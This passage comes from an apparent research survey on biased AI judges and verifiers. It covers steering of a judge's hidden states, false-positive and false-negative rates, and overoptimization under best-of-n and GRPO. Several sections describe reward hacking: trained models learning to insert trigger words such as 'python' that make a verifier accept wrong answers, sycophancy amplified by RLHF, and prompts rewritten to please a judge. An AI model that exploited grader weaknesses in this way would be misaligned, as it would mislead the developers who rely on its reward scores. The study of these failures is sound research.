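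**Steering in both directions.** A pattern in the hidden states might only accompany the biased scores without causing them. To test for a causal effect, Xu and colleagues changed the state at one layer and let the remaining layers run as usual:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state, v the direction they found for a cue, and α the strength of the push. Adding v while the judge scored an unaltered answer shifted the score as the cue would have. As a control, they pushed equally hard in five random directions. The table shows how many points each push moved the distribution of scores.

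| Cue | Cue's own direction | Random direction, average |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disapproved | 3.43 | 0.31 |
| Disliked social identity | 2.65 | 0.28 |
| Citations missing | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Shorter wording | 1.46 | 0.19 |
| Answer never reviewed | 1.13 | 0.18 |
| Answer carefully revised | 0.85 | 0.14 |

Pushing along the cue's own direction had about 6 to 11 times the effect of pushing along a random one. For the three cues tested, pushing the opposite way on answers that carried a cue closed 52% to 62% of the gap between the biased and original scores. It closed 45% to 54% when the researchers estimated the direction from one group of answers and applied it to another.

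These results show that movement along the direction is sufficient to change scores, and Xu and colleagues claim no more than that. The judge may not normally rely on the direction to the same extent. The researchers looked for the strongest push that kept the output valid and the ranking of answers reasonably intact, so the steering effects are larger than those of the written cues.

A random direction is also an easy control to beat, because in a space with 4,096 dimensions it will almost certainly have little to do with scoring. As a harder test, the researchers applied the directions of other cues, which had about 40% to 45% of the effect of the right one. Part of each direction is therefore common to several cues and may represent little more than "give a lower score", while the rest is specific to the cue.

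Xu and colleagues found the directions using only pairs in which the score had moved at least two points the expected way. The average change was below two points for every cue, so these pairs are not typical. One of their methods narrowed the unfavourable examples further, to those whose hidden states lay unusually far from the ordinary ones. They argue that a cue which doesn't move the score leaves no failure to explain, which is reasonable if the aim is to study large failures. But the study cannot show whether smaller shifts have the same internal cause, or how consistently a cue moves the state across all answers, because it left out cases where the cue had little effect or the opposite effect. The selection also makes the steering result partly expected, because the hidden state just before a score already contains information about that score. A direction taken from pairs with large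 drops is therefore bound to point partly towards lower scores.

The prediction test is a useful check because it counts any drop of at least one point. A simple linear model used Llama's position along the bias directions to predict whether a cue would cause such a drop. On three benchmarks not used to fit it, the model reached an AUC of 0.82. This is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case whose score fell as more at risk than a randomly chosen case that kept its score. Chance is 0.5. Holding out other sets of three benchmarks gave 0.80 to 0.83. GPT-4o-mini, given only the text of the answer, reached 0.62.

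The comparison with GPT-4o-mini favours the internal method, because GPT-4o-mini had not been trained on examples of lowered scores. Much of the prediction might also come from recognising which cue was present. Disapproving reviewers lowered an answer's score by 1.56 points and an emotional tone by only 0.07, so a text classifier that only identified the cue could do fairly well. If such a classifier also reached about 0.82, the internal directions would add little to prediction.

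The study did not include typos or ordinary paraphrases. To extend the explanation to them, researchers would need to show that different typos in different texts move the hidden state the same way, and that removing this movement also removes most of the shift.

### What the grader is built to check

Some graders are biased in one direction without having learned a preference. A rule that compares an answer with a key accepts only a small set of character strings. Rewriting a correct answer can easily take it outside that set, while rewriting a wrong answer will almost never make it match. A change of notation will therefore turn far more acceptances into rejections than rejections into acceptances.

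Gupta and Joshi collect evidence that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting right answers. On mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers the rules accepted were right, but on average the rules accepted only 86% to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accepted just 35% to 58%. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct and had been rejected most often because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

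One audit in the survey comes close to a direct test of surface changes. It rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms and ran them through four configurations of widely used verifiers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, so acceptance depended heavily on the details of the rule. For one configuration, white space and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle.

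*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based verifiers reject a larger share of correct answers as the model writing the answers gets stronger, possibly because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers can take more forms. On one dataset, replacing the rules with model-based verifiers raised the share of correct answers accepted from 84% to 92%.

Model-based verifiers can recognise that "0.5" equals "1/2", but the same flexibility tends to make them accept wrong answers that look right. The table gives error rates from studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed.

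| Grader and task | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Weak AI judge, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak AI judge, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% |

For the two rubric rows, a panel of stronger models supplied the verdicts treated as correct, so the panel's errors affect those rates. The trained model in the last row is an exception to the general pattern because it rejects far too much. Its test used artificially corrupted wrong answers, which may have been easy to spot.

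The tendency to accept can be so strong that a judge accepts a response containing no answer. When a response consisted only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B accepted it 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. These are not surface changes, because the answer is missing.

Some rules and tests are exceptions too. One answer-matching procedure accepted any answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more. Unit tests for programs usually err towards acceptance because they try only some of the possible inputs. The original tests of one programming benchmark accepted 15.3% of the samples that a larger set of tests rejected, although inspection found that only about half of those programs were wrong. Tests that language models wrote to fill such gaps erred towards rejection, and 61.9% of them rejected the reference solution. Gupta and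 Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what a grader checks and who built it, not on whether it is a rule or a model.

This conclusion is more accurate than the usual contrast between strict rules and lenient models, but it is harder to refute, because one can always find something in a grader's design that explains a shift after seeing it. A test has to predict the direction of the shift in advance. For example, a developer could build two versions of a checker, one that accepts only listed forms and one that rejects only answers it can prove different from the key. Rewriting correct answers without changing their meaning should then cause many false negatives in the first version and few in the second. If both versions rejected these answers equally often, the design would not explain the shift.

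To tell whether surface changes affect a model's tendency to accept wrong answers, one has to compare its verdicts on the same answers before and after the edit. An error rate on a fixed set of answers doesn't measure this shift, because a model that accepts a third of all wrong answers may do so just as often after a paraphrase.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations can be true of the same grader. A learned correlation could plausibly be stored as a stable direction in the model's hidden state. In that case, the bias comes from the correlation and reaches the score through the direction. A trained verifier's lean towards acceptance may also be a learned correlation, because its training data are part of how it was built. A string-matching rule has no training data or hidden state, so only its design can explain its bias.

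Learned correlations and unequal evidence make different predictions about typos. In Ryu and colleagues' benchmark, both can explain a shift towards biased verdicts. An experiment could separate them with a second set of passages, in which one plain sentence states that nothing favours either person, while the bias appears only if the reader combines two distant sentences. Typos would go into both sets, with the names damaged in one version and intact in another. The main predictions are:

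| Explanation | Neutral verdict needs the whole passage | Biased verdict needs the whole passage | Names left intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge associates typos with bias | More biased verdicts | More biased verdicts | Little change |
| One verdict needs more evidence | More biased verdicts | More neutral verdicts | Little change |
| Judge matches damaged names | More verdicts for the closest name | More verdicts for the closest name | Shift mostly disappears |

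Each condition would need a repeat run on the clean text as a control. With an open model, the researchers could estimate the direction in which typos move the hidden state from the first set of passages, then subtract it while the judge reads the second. If typos moved the hidden state the same way in both sets but the verdicts shifted in opposite directions, that movement alone could not explain the verdicts. A verdict shift that became smaller in the second set without reversing would suggest that a learned association and unequal evidence both contributed.

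## When selection makes a directional error worse than noise

The argument that a directional error is more dangerous than noise has four premises: the error differs between competing answers, it follows some feature of those answers, selection or training can produce more of that feature, and increasing the feature lowers quality. If the error is the same for every answer, it doesn't affect the choice between them. If the feature doesn't lower quality, a directional error may harm a single round of selection no more than noise would.

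### Shifts that every answer shares

Applying the same penalty to every answer changes neither the ranking nor the advantages in GRPO. If a judge takes one point off every answer because the question contains typos, best-of-n still returns the same answer. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out that rescaling the scores does not affect best-of-n either, as long as their order stays the same. A judge that compresses its scores into the range from 7 to 9 therefore picks the same answer as one that uses the whole scale, provided the compression creates no ties.

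*Shop-R1* (2025) proves that multiplying every reward in a GRPO group by the same positive number also changes nothing. A shift shared by all answers to a question has no effect even if its size differs between questions, because each question has its own group. According to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), crediting every answer with the success of the group as a whole has no effect on training either.

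This limits the importance of some of the shifts described earlier. Language models rarely misspell words, so sixteen answers from one model to the same question will hardly differ in spelling. A judge's reaction to typos could therefore distort a comparison between text from a forum and text from a magazine but have little influence on training. Length, lists, tone and stated confidence do vary between samples, so a bias about them can have more effect. A shift shared by all the answers still matters when someone uses the absolute score, for example to keep only answers that score at least 8.

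When the answers do differ, even a tiny bias can have a large effect. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that in groups of two, only the order of the rewards affects the advantages. If two answers are equally good and the one with bullet points scores 0.01 higher, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the gap were ten points, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO skips that division, so the advantages would be +0.005 and −0.005. Noise also breaks ties, but it favours bullet points in one group and plain text in the next, so most of its effect cancels out over many groups.

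### The same scores with opposite results

A small model shows what happens when the error does vary. For each answer, let Q be content that the judge scores correctly, F the amount of some feature that the judge rewards, and e random noise. All three are independent standard normal variables. Let m now stand for the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, not the signed mean shift. For n = 16, m is 1.77.

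Take a noisy judge first. True quality is Q and the score is Q + 2e. The score has variance 1 + 4 = 5, so the winner's expected score is m√5. Only part of that high score reflects quality. For normal variables, the expected quality of an answer is its score multiplied by the covariance of quality and score, divided by the variance of the score. Here that ratio is 1/5, and the winner's expected quality is

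m√5 × 1/5 = m/√5 ≈ +0.79

A perfect judge would have reached 1.77 and a random choice 0, so the noise wastes more than half of the possible gain.

Now suppose the judge has no noise but rewards a feature that makes answers worse, such as padding that displaces useful content. True quality is Q − F and the score is Q + 2F. The variance of the score is 5 again. The covariance of quality and score is 1 − 2 = −1, so each extra point of score now predicts a loss of one fifth of a point in quality:

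m√5 × (−1/5) = −m/√5 ≈ −0.79

Picking the highest-scoring of 16 is now worse than picking at random. The scores have exactly the same distribution as before, and the winner's score averages 3.95 in both cases, so nobody could tell the two judges apart from their scores alone.

In this example, score minus true quality is 2e for the noisy judge and 3F for the biased one, so the biased judge's error is larger. That difference in size does not explain the reversal. If true quality is Q − F and the score is Q − F + 3e, the noise is as large as the biased judge's error, but the winner's expected quality is +1.06.

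The cost of the feature does explain it. If each unit of F lowers quality by c, the winner's expected quality is m(1 − 2c)/√5:

| Quality lost per unit of F | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.46 | +0.79 | +1.05 |
| 0.25 | +0.23 | +0.39 | +0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.79 | −1.05 |

In the top row, F does not lower quality, and the result is the same as for noise because F takes the place of e in the algebra. This row covers pure surface features, which by definition do not change the content. In one round of selection, a judge's bias toward bullet points therefore does no more damage than random error of the same variance.

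A bias towards bulleted answers does more damage if the bulleted candidates also tend to have worse content, whether or not the bullets are the cause. But if longer answers are better on average, a bias towards length reduces the benefit of selection less than noise would.

### What averaging removes

Even when F does not lower quality, adding judges reduces random noise but not a directional error that they all share. If k judges have independent noise, the variance of their average score is 1 + 4/k, and the winner's expected quality is m/√(1 + 4/k). This rises from 0.79 with one judge to 1.25 with four, and approaches 1.77 with very many. But if every judge rewards F equally, their average is still Q + 2F, however many judges there are. Real panels fall between these two cases because judges share some errors and not others.

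Removing noise can even lower the quality of the selected candidate. Suppose true quality is Q − F and a single judge's score is Q + 2F + 2e. The best of 16 by that score has an expected quality of −m/3, or −0.59. Averaging many such judges removes the noise but lowers expected quality to −0.79, because the judges' shared bias then has more influence on which candidate is selected.

The same distinction holds in reinforcement learning. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that averaging over more trajectories (complete runs of the model) reduces zero-mean reward noise but not a systematic reward bias. It also finds that when the noise in each score can't be reduced below a certain floor, however many resources are used, the best plan is to use as few resources as possible on each score and collect more of them. If those scores shared a bias, collecting more would make the reward estimate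 more precise without correcting the bias.

### What a model can learn to produce

Training also differs from selection because it changes how often a feature appears in the first place. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a simple rule for this. Let g be any measurable property of an answer, r its reward, and β the strength with which training pushes towards reward. For weak training,

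change in average g ≈ β × Cov(g, r)

where the covariance is taken over the original model's answers to one question. Fresh noise has no covariance with any property of the text, so on average it pushes the model nowhere. A rewarded feature does have one. In the example above, Cov(F, r) = 2, and training steadily increases F.

The effect of stronger training can be calculated exactly in the ideal case, where training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers contain a list, that a list adds 0.64 points to the reward (the figure worked out earlier from annotators' choices), and that rewards are otherwise distributed alike with and without lists. With the same bias in the reward model, the share of answers with lists rises to 45% at β = 1 and 91% at β = 5.

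The same formula can also be used to compare training with best-of-n. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far a model's answers have moved from the original distribution. For best-of-n it is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 for n = 16. The table shows expected quality in the Q, F and e model, with ideal training stopped at that divergence.

| Method | Noise | Rewarded feature, no cost | Rewarded feature, costly |
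|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16, one judge | +0.79 | +0.79 | −0.79 |
| Best of 16, average of 16 judges | +1.58 | +0.79 | −0.79 |
| Ideal training | +1.92 | +0.86 | −0.86 |

Training with enough samples averages out the noise entirely. It still misses more than half the possible gain, because most of the change in the model goes toward adding F, a feature it can add without penalty.

This result assumes that the noise is drawn anew each time a text is scored. If a reward model always makes the same irregular error on the same text, the model in training can learn that error. In the ideal calculation, such an error is as exploitable as F. In practice it should be harder to exploit, because the model would have to learn the errors one text at a time, while a habit such as "use more lists" carries over to new questions.

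Shapira and colleagues tested whether the direction of a bias predicts the direction of change. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n selected more agreeing responses on those questions and fewer on the others. Agreeing with a false claim is a matter of content, but the same mathematics applies to surface features.

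Their formula also contains the first premise. For a feature that is either present or absent, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the original model's answers that have it. If the model always or never agrees with the user, there is nothing to amplify. They add that under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can reverse the effect even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

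### Overoptimization curves

Goodhart's law, which is much older than AI judges, states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to chart this effect systematically for language models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers to supply the "gold" score. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimized against the smaller models.

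The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose that formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their curves bent downwards less.

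The researchers suspect that the gold score declines because strong optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range of lengths but not beyond it. Noise in the labels cannot explain the decline, because the answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as better. The researchers ruled out independent, normally distributed error in the reward model with the same regression formula used above for the noisy judge. Under that kind of error, the gold score lags behind but never falls.

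The example with Q and F does not reproduce this curve either, because its winner either improves or worsens steadily as n grows. A peak requires a feature whose relationship with quality changes. A developer who checks for bias only among ordinary answers could therefore find none and still encounter it later in training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not fix the decline.

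Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. It grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. The logarithm makes progress slow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M and so raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The researchers then added random errors that flipped 33.6% of the labels. The gain still grew with the square root of ln M, although the fit was slightly looser.

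That is good evidence that reward learning tolerates random label errors, but the quality of the fit describes only the shape of the curve, not how much the errors reduced the gain. The errors also followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so they fell mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a wrong label does little harm. Labels that lean consistently towards one feature differ from random errors because optimization can make the lean more visible, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note.

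### Noise that ruins selection

The strongest objection to the whole argument is that an error with no consistent direction can be just as destructive. Imagine a judge that scores nearly every answer perfectly. One answer in a thousand, chosen at random, gets an enormous bonus, and another gets an enormous penalty, with sizes that vary widely. The average error is zero. If true quality is a standard normal variable, the expected quality of the winner is:

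| Candidates | 16 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's expected quality | 1.74 | 2.27 | 1.19 | 0.02 |

With 5,000 candidates, almost every winner owes its place to a bonus, so its quality is no better than average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general form of this result. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is heavy-tailed enough, independent of quality, and much more prone to extremes than quality is, then choosing answers with ever higher scores eventually yields only average quality. This happens because an extremely high score is far more likely to come from a large error than from excellent work.

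A penalty on KL divergence doesn't solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues show that, when rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while barely diverging from the original model, by occasionally producing extremely overrated outputs. But if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, enough optimization can raise quality without limit.

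Gui and colleagues find a similar division when quality has an upper limit. As n grows, the quality of the best-of-n choice approaches that limit if the errors are independent and normal. It levels off below the limit if the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often, and returns to the average if the errors are heavy-tailed.

Even normally distributed noise can make selection fail if the noise's size depends on answer quality. Suppose half of all answers are good and the judge always scores them 1. The other half are poor and deserve 0, but the judge gives each +3 or −3 with equal probability. The average error is zero for both good and poor answers. The highest-scoring of n answers is good with probability 0.75ⁿ − 0.25ⁿ, which is 50% for one answer, 31% for four and 1% for sixteen. Kwa and colleagues give a version of this with normal errors in a footnote.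 Gui and colleagues prove that such noise can make best-of-n worse than random choice. In one of their simulations where best-of-n failed, the scores still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

So noise is not always safer, but averaging helps in this example. If the errors are independent each time, a large panel gives the poor answers an average of 0 and picks good ones. Training that only subtracts the group mean also favours the good answers in the long run, because their average reward is higher. Both methods would fail if a judge consistently gave poor answers +3.

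To gauge how common these failures are in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined scores from two open reward models on random text, and from one of them on text from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. A search for overrated text found nothing that a model could exploit without a large KL divergence. Using the best find 1% of the time would have required more than 13 units of KL divergence to gain about 0.02 points of reward. Judges that mark from 1 to 10 and verifiers that give 0 or 1 have bounded errors, though these errors can still depend on quality.

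Gui and colleagues checked 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations, all on code-writing tasks, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With InternLM2-7B, accuracy fell from the start, by 17.1 points in total. If wrong programs get the highest scores, the error probably isn't independent noise. The study did not establish what the reward models were responding to.

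Kwa and colleagues similarly think the decline that Gao and colleagues observed earlier came from a link between error and quality, because the reward models in their own tests looked light-tailed. This supports the argument about directional errors only indirectly, since the two studies used different reward models, and the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues used may have had heavier tails.

### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

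Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) object in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that not all reward errors are harmful. They classify errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by their effect on how quickly training improves true quality.

A wrong reward is harmless if it is still below the model's current average reward. Training discourages a bad answer whether its reward is −1 or −0.5, as long as the average is higher than both. A wrong reward is also harmless if the model almost never gives the answer it applies to. To guarantee this, the answer's initial probability must be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

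The beneficial errors are more surprising. Suppose that the best answer deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and that the model initially gives the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. Training with accurate rewards therefore concentrates on the mediocre answer first, and can stay there for a very long time. If the grader wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training moves straight towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

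The proof uses a simplified model with a single question and exact gradients, but an experiment with a real language model supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was initially much easier for the model, giving half credit for satisfying either one could lead it to learn only the easy one, while a reward for satisfying both led it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. In some cases, though, half credit worked better despite a large initial gap.

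A directional shift could help in the same way if it lowered the rewards of mediocre answers and spared the best ones, but nothing about a bias towards lists or against informal English makes that likely. A grader's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how harmful its errors will be. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the resulting improvement with each reward model's ranking accuracy. A version of accuracy that ignores mistakes that are probably harmless predicted improvement better than the standard one, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

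### Selection, training and prompt tuning

Best-of-n can only return an answer the model has already written. If one answer in 10,000 contains a feature that the judge overrates, a set of 16 candidates includes such an answer about 0.16% of the time, and the chance is the same for the next set. Training, however, changes the model. Over 10,000 groups of 16, the feature would appear about 16 times even if the model did not change, and each time the judge rewards it, training makes it more likely to appear again. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports that, at equal error rates, errors tied to the model's own outputs did more damage in training than independent errors.

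Prompt tuning, in which a developer or a program repeatedly rewrites a system's instructions to raise its score, also accumulates directional error, though it changes no weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one rewrite raised the share of explanations that an AI judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. This example comes from only one production system, but it is close to a pure directional shift.

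It would be convenient if the method that moves a model furthest were always the most dangerous. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gain, so the measure cannot rank the two. Wahi gives a numerical example in which the position of the error matters more than the distance:

| Answer | Initial probability | True quality | Score A | Score B |
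|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Average quality starts at 0.31. Score A overrates two rare answers. When best-of-n selects by Score A, quality rises to 0.68 with eight candidates, then falls to 0.35 with 64 and approaches 0.10 as more are added. Score B overrates the most common answer, and quality falls immediately, to 0.18 with two candidates and 0.05 with four.

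Wahi also models prompt tuning as a method that can shift probabilities in only one way and by a limited amount. This restriction helps under score A, where quality ends at 0.60, but under score B quality ends at 0.04. Limiting how far a system can shift protects it from errors on answers it rarely gives, but not from errors on answers it already gives half the time.

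## Training on errors that reward wrong answers

When a verifier supplies the reward, the harm from false positives depends more on whether the model being trained can learn to cause them than on how often they occur. Random errors are the simplest case, because a short calculation gives their effect.

### Random errors and the index J

Suppose a verifier accepts every wrong answer with the same probability, the false-positive rate (FPR), and rejects every right answer with the same probability, the false-negative rate (FNR). A right answer then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is

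J = 1 − FPR − FNR

which is known as Youden's index. A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has J = 0.

GRPO compares each reward with the group average. If a share a of the answers is right, the average reward is FPR + aJ, and subtracting it leaves

right answer: (1 − a)J
wrong answer: −aJ

With a perfect verifier these would be 1 − a and −a, so random errors multiply the whole signal by J. With a false-positive rate of 20%, a false-negative rate of 10%, and a group in which a quarter of the answers are right, a right answer gets 0.525 instead of 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.175 instead of −0.25. Both are 70% of the clean signal. In a large group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation lowers this to about 63%, because the errors also increase the spread of the rewards.

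Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use J to predict the whole course of training. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. In a simplified model with large groups and small updates, they find

rate of change of p = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, and noise affects only how long this takes. At J = 0.5 it takes roughly twice as many steps. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, training teaches it to be wrong.

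To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and randomly flipped the unit test verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
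| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The outcome changes sharply at J = 0. Training with a verifier at J = −0.1, which is only slightly worse than a coin toss, eliminated nearly all the correct answers. There is weaker evidence for the other half of the prediction, that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training, because the noisy runs were still behind when they stopped. The prediction also assumes no KL penalty. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the original, and this pull balances the weakened signal at a point that depends on J, so extra steps do not close the gap.

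In the two rows with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues see this as support for their theory of late training, but that theory predicts the opposite, because in it wrong answers disappear faster when there are no false negatives. The start of training offers a better explanation. In a group of eight, with each answer 12.8% likely to be right, the GRPO formula gives an expected advantage gap between right and wrong answers of 0.75 if the verifier makes only false negatives, and 0.60 if it makes only false positives. The gap is larger with false negatives because an accepted answer stands out more when the other seven are rejected. This calculation treats every problem as equally hard, so it is only a rough guide.

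Other experiments confirm that models can sometimes learn despite a lot of random error in their rewards. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were clean. It learned nothing when they flipped the rewards on half the questions, where J is zero. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with flips on 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

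The effect of flipping rewards also depends on whether the flips apply to whole groups or individual answers. In another experiment, flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups left the best result within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual answers lowered results by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A further study used a fixed training length and a KL penalty but no clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can move the model. Random flips lowered its models' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. J therefore predicts the direction of learning fairly well, with exceptions, but predicts the size of the loss poorly.

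### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

All of this assumes the model has no influence over the errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It calls an error systematic if it depends on something in the question or the answer, such as a keyword. A model can learn to write the keyword, which raises the false-positive rate during training.

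The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can check these sums exactly, so the researchers knew each model's true accuracy throughout. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers to each. Both models started at about 20% accuracy, and training with a correct verifier raised this to around 90%. The researchers then introduced one kind of verifier error at a time. The table gives accuracy on 500 fresh questions after training, rounded to whole percentages.

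| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86% | 94% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84% | 90% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82% | 87% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84% | 80% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69% | 54% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 67% | 51% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64% | 54% |
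| Accepts anything containing "python" | 1% | 2% |

Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors as a delay. That description fits Qwen, which lost at most 4 points. But OLMo finished 14 points lower when the verifier rejected half its right answers, and it is unclear whether more training steps would have closed the gap. Systematic rejection of right answers in a common format also mostly caused a delay.

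The systematic false positives did far more damage. Accuracy rose and then plateaued under the near-miss rules and under "Certainly", and it collapsed under "python". With the near-miss rules, the false-positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer in a group then earned the same reward, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from, so training did not push the model to turn near misses into exact answers.

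### Why one word stalled training and another ruined it

The rewarded word changed the models' whole way of answering. With "Certainly" as the trigger, the model opened with "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output, and its arithmetic was poor. One such response gave −33.0534 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637.

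To measure this, the researchers define the conditional advantage of a trigger t as

C(t) = the average of A* over all answers that contain t

where A* is the advantage an answer would get from a correct verifier. Take the earlier group of eight, in which each of the two right answers has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If three of the answers contain the phrase and one of those is right, C is 0.19. If all three are wrong, it is −0.58.

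They then trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
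| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that went with right answers led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, because the model learned them along with correct arithmetic. The phrases in the last two rows have almost the same conditional advantage, but the rarer one faded and left accuracy close to that of clean training. The more common one spread until the model repeated its instructions ("reason step by step") without answering.

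The difference could depend on whether the model learns to use the trigger before it learns to do the sums. An answer with the trigger always gets a reward of 1, while other answers get an average reward equal to the model's accuracy. The trigger therefore adds 0.8 to the average reward at 20% accuracy but only 0.1 at 90%, so training does little to reinforce a phrase that is still rare once the model can do the sums. With four answers per question, a phrase with an initial frequency of 12.8% appears in 42% of groups, compared with 22% for a phrase at 5.9%. However, each phrase had only one training run, and a twofold difference in frequency is weak evidence for a general rule.

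The main pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and the larger OLMo3-32B, but it depended on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty rule did not harm it. The same model collapsed under most of the near-miss rules, perhaps because it could already produce near misses easily. The trigger's reliability also mattered. When "python" earned its undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the models no longer exploited the trigger.

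### A tolerance on one side only

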